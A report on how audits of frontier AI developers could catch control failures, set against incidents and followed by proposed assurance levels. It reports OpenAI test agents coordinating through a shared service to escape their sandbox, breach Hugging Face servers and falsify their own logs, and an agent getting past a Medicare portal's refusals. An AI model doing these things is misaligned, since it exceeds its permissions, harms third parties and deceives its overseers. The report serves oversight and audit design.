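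Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed as intended. OpenAI found that its models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack came from those 198. Some agents kept going for days, using increasingly risky methods. They reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package service, then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

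Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security alert about other activity on OpenAI's network led its investigators to the agents. They connected the two events on July 20, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had received earlier warnings. OpenAI says in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating through the package service, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. By July 4, the agents' activity had overwhelmed the service. Staff found that someone had gained administrator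 access. They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, but the response leaders did not realise how significant the communication between agents was. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

Several items on Northmere's form could have passed during these weeks. Staff investigated the June alert and made a decision, which would satisfy item 5 if they did so within a day. An item 8 test of direct connections could also have passed, since OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on July 9, before the agent got out by another route. A follow-up audit on July 7 could have found every recent repair in place, because nobody had yet discovered the flaw that the agents later used.

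An inspector would have had a better chance of finding the missing monitors. Comparing a list of the places where agents could use software tools with a list of the places being monitored would probably have revealed the gap. Item 6 would not have helped, because it tests whether anyone notices when monitoring stops, and these monitors had never started. OpenAI says the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But by August the company had used what it knew about the attack to improve its review methods, so the monitors available in July might have done less well.

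The investigators also found that some agents had learned to make one command appear in their own logs as a different one. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Auditors normally worry about staff altering records, but here the system under test had altered them, so an inspector would need a second log that the agents could not write to.

Routine forms in early 2026 probably did not ask whether agents with separate assignments might find one another, divide up the work and attack another company. But after an internal team saw a message board in May, OpenAI could have started checking everywhere for such communication between agents.

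### A notice that took 84 days

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which Services Australia runs. The agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around the blocks and read both public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it also created a small test file on the server. The portal was meant for aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

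The Medicare portal's own restrictions should have stopped OpenAI's agent, which lacked the safeguards typical of public models. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company did not recognise the intrusion until a retrospective review, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered billions of test and training runs, so a random sample would probably have missed this one.

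OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12 but did not email Services Australia until September 10. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days between the access and the email. OpenAI sent the message to an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. Agency staff saw it almost 36 hours later.

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a vague or mistaken warning would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days of receiving the email, and OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it continued to investigate. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later conceded to a parliamentary inquiry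 that it could have done so, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

Late notice is easy to check if the company has a deadline, because the inspector only has to compare two dates. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit that did this for Services Australia. Of 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven financial years, it reported 117 at least 50 days after becoming aware of them.

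It is less clear which deadline an auditor could have held OpenAI to. Australia was still considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents when Kwon gave evidence in October. On September 16, six days after the email, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its models took against the company's intentions. The company said in a statement, quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, that the industry had no clear standard for such reports. An auditor using Northmere's item 9 to check whether staff reported incidents "on time" would also lack a clear deadline if Northmere had never set one.

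The result of an audit would also have depended on its date. An inspector in July could have found every known incident reported on time, because OpenAI did not yet know about this incident. By late August, an inspector could have found the Medicare entry and asked why nobody had told the Australians.

A routine checklist item would probably not have exposed the intrusion itself. An agent that researches questions on the open web needs permission to visit many sites, and visiting a public statistics portal was reasonable. Item 8 covers where an agent can go, but this agent's fault was what it did after the portal refused its request. To detect that, an inspector would have had to test the agent on a harmless imitation of a restricted site and see whether it accepted the refusal.

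### Where the five reasons apply

Three of the four incidents happened during internal research or testing. An audit limited to products on sale would have excluded the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare intrusion and all three of Anthropic's breaches. The declared scope would have to list environments, including those that contractors run, as well as models. A developer may sell a model and also test it elsewhere with its filters off and far more freedom to act, so listing every model on sale would not have been enough.

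The table sorts the incidents by the five reasons a routine audit can miss a fault. Its entries are inferences, and each incident appears in several rows because more than one thing went wrong.

| Reason for missing the fault | GPT-4o update | Anthropic's tests | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No item covers it | No release test for sycophancy | Unlikely to be the reason; network checks are familiar | Agents cooperating without permission | Agent working around a refusal |
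| The sample or period misses it | Faulty version in use for about five days | Six harmful runs among 141,006 | Breach of Hugging Face lasted about three days | One intrusion in a review of billions of runs |
| The records mislead | Good scores outweighed testers' doubts | Instructions said there was no internet access | A reviewed alert looked settled; agents altered some logs | No incident on file until August |
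| It lies outside the declared scope | No; the model was on sale | Contractor's test environment | Internal tests, mainly of an unreleased model | Internal test |
| It lies between controls | Changes looked sound separately | Filters off because the environment was supposedly sealed | Sandbox relied on a shared service, with reasoning monitors absent | Portal's blocks failed and OpenAI noticed nothing |

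The problem in the scope row is probably the easiest to correct, since a regulator can require a company to include internal tests. But an inspector with a wider scope could still miss the flaw. In the Hugging Face case, an inspector with full access could have tested the sandbox's direct connections, found them closed and moved on.

### Faults that a form could have checked

A checklist audit could detect some of these weaknesses. An inspector can test whether a supposedly sealed environment has internet access, compare the date a problem was discovered with the date notice was given, and check whether monitoring covers each place where agents work. An inspector could also detect the missing sycophancy test, because OpenAI had already stated in writing that its models should avoid the behaviour.

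Nobody could have written an equally specific checklist item for the way OpenAI's agents recruited one another, assigned tasks and joined an attack that some of them recognised as out of bounds. The Medicare agent's response to a refusal is an intermediate case. Security testers already knew that agents might exceed their permissions, but to catch this, the checklist would have needed a test of how the agent behaved on an ordinary research task.

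A checklist can be useful without predicting every new behaviour if it covers the controls that might catch one. Someone who had never imagined a message board for agents could still have asked whether OpenAI was monitoring the agents' reasoning and who had the authority to stop a test. Such a question would have been the most useful item before the Hugging Face attack. It might still have failed, since staff who saw the agents' messages in June let the run continue.

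In both that decision and the launch of GPT-4o, people at OpenAI saw a sign of trouble and decided to go ahead. An inspector can check that the company recorded the warning, named someone to decide and kept the reasons. Judging the decision itself takes an expert who understands the system, and that expert should judge it on what staff knew at the time.

### Failures that never became public

All this evidence comes from incidents that somebody discovered and disclosed. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in 2026 until Reuters reported it, although employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. Information Age reports that by October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. The four incidents may therefore be unusual, and nobody can use them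 to estimate how often each kind of control fails.

The companies also wrote most of the accounts. They have the best evidence, but they also have an interest in emphasising causes they can easily correct. OpenAI stresses that its customer products have safeguards the agents lacked, while Anthropic stresses a misunderstanding with a contractor. Both points are relevant, but outsiders have limited means of checking what the companies left out. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that OpenAI had not released logs requested in an earlier letter.

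Even the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack was tightly limited. Investigators from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and received more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The training incidents in May and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope, so the account of those early warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigators also read the enormous transcripts with AI tools that were often unreliable, and some messages were missing from their data.

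METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the pressure makes them easier to assess. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations with deeper access, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents.

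Hindsight makes a checklist look better than it would have been. A connection test seems obvious after a breach through an open connection, as does a sycophancy test after the GPT-4o update. Before the event, an inspector with two weeks would have had to pick each test from hundreds of possible items. The connection test depends less on hindsight than the others because network security staff have long used such tests, whereas the idea of checking for message boards between agents comes mostly from knowing that there was one. A fairer trial would have inspectors who don't know about the incident apply an existing form to the company's records from the week before, then count what they find.

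Incident reports also leave out the failures that audits prevented. Suppose 100 test environments each have a connection left open by mistake. Auditors find and close 90 of these connections, and three of the remaining ten lead to break-ins. The public would read three reports of failed controls and nothing about the 90 faults the audits caught. Measuring how well audits work would require a count of the faults that auditors found and companies corrected before they caused an incident. The audit summaries that Illinois will require from 2028 could supply part of that count, if companies describe individual faults rather than only stating that they substantially complied.

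## Assessment methods that go beyond the checklist

An inspector with a checklist would probably not have found the message board that OpenAI's agents made for themselves. Auditors need more time, more access and the freedom to investigate anything odd if they are to find faults that nobody has listed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which give auditors progressively more of each. At every level, the auditors state how confident they are and what they had to take on trust.

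### Judging a company by one of its parts

The levels respond to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. Suppose an auditor spends three weeks on Northmere's chat assistant, correctly finds that its filters are strong and that staff review alerts promptly, and reports that Northmere controls its risks well. But the auditor never saw the far less restricted agent that Northmere's engineers use in-house.

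Auditors may also test settings that the company later changes, or that never matched the ones customers use. Components that are safe on their own may be dangerous together. A company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights exposed to theft. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

### Four levels of assurance

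In the table, black-box access means auditors can send requests to a system and read its answers. With gray-box access they also see some of its internal workings, and with white-box access they see all of them.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box, to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; some red teaming; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic filter failures | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; concealment |
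| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box, to key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red teaming; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice where auditors looked; selective reporting of good results | Faults in areas the auditors did not sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
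| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box, to all models; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as managers make them | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion or tampering with the monitors |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with logs that reveal tampering; buildings at short notice | Several independent teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

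Auditors at level 1 would probably miss the filter that Northmere's sales team switched off for four customers, because they largely accept the company's account of its own practice. Auditors at level 2 would find it if their sample included those customers. At level 3, automated monitoring should record the change on the day it happens.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. The lists of what each level can detect are also expert judgements, since nobody has measured detection rates by level. Even full access may not be enough, since Shenoy, Zang and colleagues reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November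 2026) that auditors with full records missed most of the planted faults.

Level 1 audits already exist. Brundage and colleagues say one of the first was METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model secretly works against the company. To review Anthropic's pilot report on this risk, METR (2025) used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

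A later review can assess how well a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers AI systems doing AI research, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An inspector who checked only whether Anthropic had evidence would have recorded a pass.

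### Matching methods to missed faults

Live tests are most useful when the records are misleading. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. An auditor of the model checks whether filters still block harmful answers when someone tries hard to get past them. An auditor of the surrounding systems tests controls in live service and checks, for example, that the logs capture the relevant interactions. At Northmere, an auditor could send a forbidden but harmless request through a business customer's account, then look for the filter's verdict, the log entry, the alert and the reviewer's note. This test follows one request through four controls, so it can also expose faults between them.

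Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing new techniques. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about governance last longest. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore repeat the attacks on filters more often than the review of committee minutes.

A live test is less useful if the company then releases something different. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so it could not independently confirm that the fix worked.

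Auditors can reduce this problem by proving that the audited model is the deployed one. At level 2, they would develop a statistical signature of the model they tested, such as a pattern in its answers to a fixed set of requests, and look for the same signature in the public service. This addresses faults outside the declared scope, because it shows whether the company deployed a different model. It may not reveal a change to a filter, because the model behind the filter stays the same, so auditors also have to compare the settings.

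Continuous monitoring can catch faults that fall outside the sample or the audit period. A check on one random day will probably miss a filter that is off for 14 days, while a program that reads the setting every hour will catch it within an hour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats this kind of monitoring as a statistical problem. The auditor defines a limit that the system must stay within, then continually estimates from noisy data the probability that the system has broken it. Even a reliable monitor produces false alarms. If one hourly check in a thousand wrongly reports a fault, monitoring a single setting will produce about nine false alarms a year.

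Agreeing on the limit can be harder than agreeing on the measurement. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same for every group. More data would not have settled that argument. A monitor for "unsafe behaviour" has the same problem, which an hourly check of whether a filter is on avoids.

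A review triggered by a major change is the best remedy when the checklist has no item for a new feature, such as Northmere's voice mode. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers. If any of these changes materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviews it. Nobody has yet agreed on what counts as material, so a company could call an awkward change minor. Northmere's auditor could list the material changes beforehand, including any new tool, new type of input or relaxed filter.

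Interviews can also reveal a fault that no checklist item covers, or a system that the company left out of the audit. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI's staff, for instance, knew about the German wiki weeks before the public did.

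Unannounced visits help when staff would otherwise tidy up the evidence before the auditor arrives. Brundage and colleagues include them only at level 4, but an auditor with standing read-only access could check a setting on any day without visiting or giving notice.

Returning inspectors tend to look in familiar places, as they seem to have done in Florida's restaurants. Rotating auditors addresses this narrower problem with sampling. Rotation is easy when many people can do the work, but few people can audit frontier AI, and a developer may worry about giving its secrets to a new team every year.

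### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This could make several of these methods practical, because evaluators who are already there can interview staff, watch decisions and check settings without arranging a visit.

Six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic announced the arrangement on October 15. It cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest tier carry out narrow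 investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation on this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report.

METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries its architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share details when there is a strong enough reason. Excluding customer data protects people's privacy but limits what METR can learn about deployment controls. If a filter were off for four customers, METR might see the changed setting but could not read those customers' conversations to learn what had got through.

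OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
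- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

These assessments focus on training and internal use, where three of the four incidents in the previous section occurred. But they will not replace an audit of identity checks, account suspensions or filters on products that customers already use.

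The terms are also more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the blogger thezvi reaches a similar view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but says the access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

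Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, allow a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

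The rule on conversations is more worrying. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Such an employee therefore cannot raise a concern privately this way, and staff may already be cautious after October's dismissals. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

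On these terms, neither company has reached level 3, at which auditors can examine any system and interview everyone relevant. Both arrangements still go well beyond a two-week checklist audit. Apollo's four months will last until at least mid-March 2027, so it will be some time before there is evidence of what its team can find.

### Quarterly tests of AI agents

Companies that build products on frontier models will rarely have resident evaluators. A cheaper option is to combine a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. According to Desai, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) recently announced a joint offering of the two.

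The audit firm Sensiba says AIUC-1 requires an accredited auditor to review the production code, configuration and logs. The agent must then be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs, says the test scenarios come from real incidents and that testers repeat them every quarter. AIUC-1 fills part of the gap that SOC 2 leaves. The accounting firm KPMG expects revised SOC 2 criteria to cover AI too.

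Quarterly tests roughly keep pace with major model releases, but they are too infrequent to check settings reliably. Four evenly spaced one-day tests a year have a 15% chance of catching a control that fails for 14 days.

Sensiba and Schellman both earn money from this work, so their praise is weak evidence of its quality. AIUC tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. It has a reason to be strict because it could lose money if an agent it insures causes harm, but it also earns more if more companies pass. Publishing the share of agents that fail at the first attempt would help outsiders judge which incentive is stronger.

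### Cost and secrecy

A $1 million level 2 audit would cost the smallest developer under the Illinois law about 0.2% of its annual revenue, and a level 3 audit, at $5 million a year, would cost it about 1%. Large developers can easily afford this, but smaller firms may not. Desai warns that expensive assurance would leave gaps in the market if smaller firms could not take part. Brundage and colleagues would use the lower levels where a mistaken conclusion would do less harm, and hope that automation will reduce costs. These prices exclude the time the company's own engineers spend answering questions and retrieving records.

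Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because some of the information that helps an auditor judge a risk is also valuable to competitors, spies and criminals. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a separate team reads the sensitive files in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict. Auditors can also work on monitored company computers, or divide the material so that nobody sees all of it. They could also use a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that lets an auditor run tests without seeing the model's weights or revealing the test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small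 systems not in commercial use.

These measures make it reasonable to let auditors see more, but they leave open what the public may read. METR's right to object to Anthropic's redactions is a good compromise. Readers still cannot tell whether a hidden passage mattered, although a regulator with the unredacted report could.

### Too few auditors, and who pays them

Anthropic is giving six independent researchers employee-level access, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and he expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.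 He is probably right about a complete audit, but six people can investigate a few important claims thoroughly if they choose those claims themselves.

Gomez and colleagues point out that ordinary skills in auditing IT, security and resilience transfer well to access controls, logging and incident response. A lead auditor could give that work to an established firm and save the scarce AI specialists for the models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders and experts ranked better audit protocols seventh among the most important priorities in AI security. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. Irregular also supplied the misconfigured environment in Anthropic's breaches, so someone still needs to check the work of specialist auditors.

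The shortage of auditors makes independence harder. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An AI audit firm with six equal clients would get about 17% from each, and there are barely more than six frontier developers. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let specialists with shares contribute to narrow technical tasks if they disclose their holdings.

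Changing how auditors are paid, one of the reforms tested together in Gujarat, would probably help more. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued against such business ties in an open letter.

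An unpaid evaluator can still depend on a developer, because the developer might withdraw access after a critical report. A regulator could remove both the financial pressure and the risk of losing access by charging developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and guaranteeing their access by law.

### Judgements that are hard to compare or appeal

An expert's opinion that a company's safety argument is weak is harder to appeal than a failed checklist item, where the company can dispute the count or the criterion. It is also harder for customers to compare with an opinion about a rival. The science of evaluation does not yet help much. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation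 at Stanford University, added that results vary more as the scope widens from a model to a system and then to several agents. Two thorough audits could therefore differ because the auditors made different choices, not because one company is safer.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors set their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, and document their work well enough for another team to repeat it. They also suggest that the company be able to have its objections recorded, and that an arbitrator settle any remaining dispute. These rules make a judgement easier to challenge, but it is still harder to compare than a count of late reviews.

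Auditors can limit the problem by reporting counts and opinions separately. Northmere can contest a count of late reviews by producing the records. To contest an opinion that its alert threshold is too high, it would need new evidence, which it could get by lowering the threshold for a month and counting the real attacks that the old setting would have missed.
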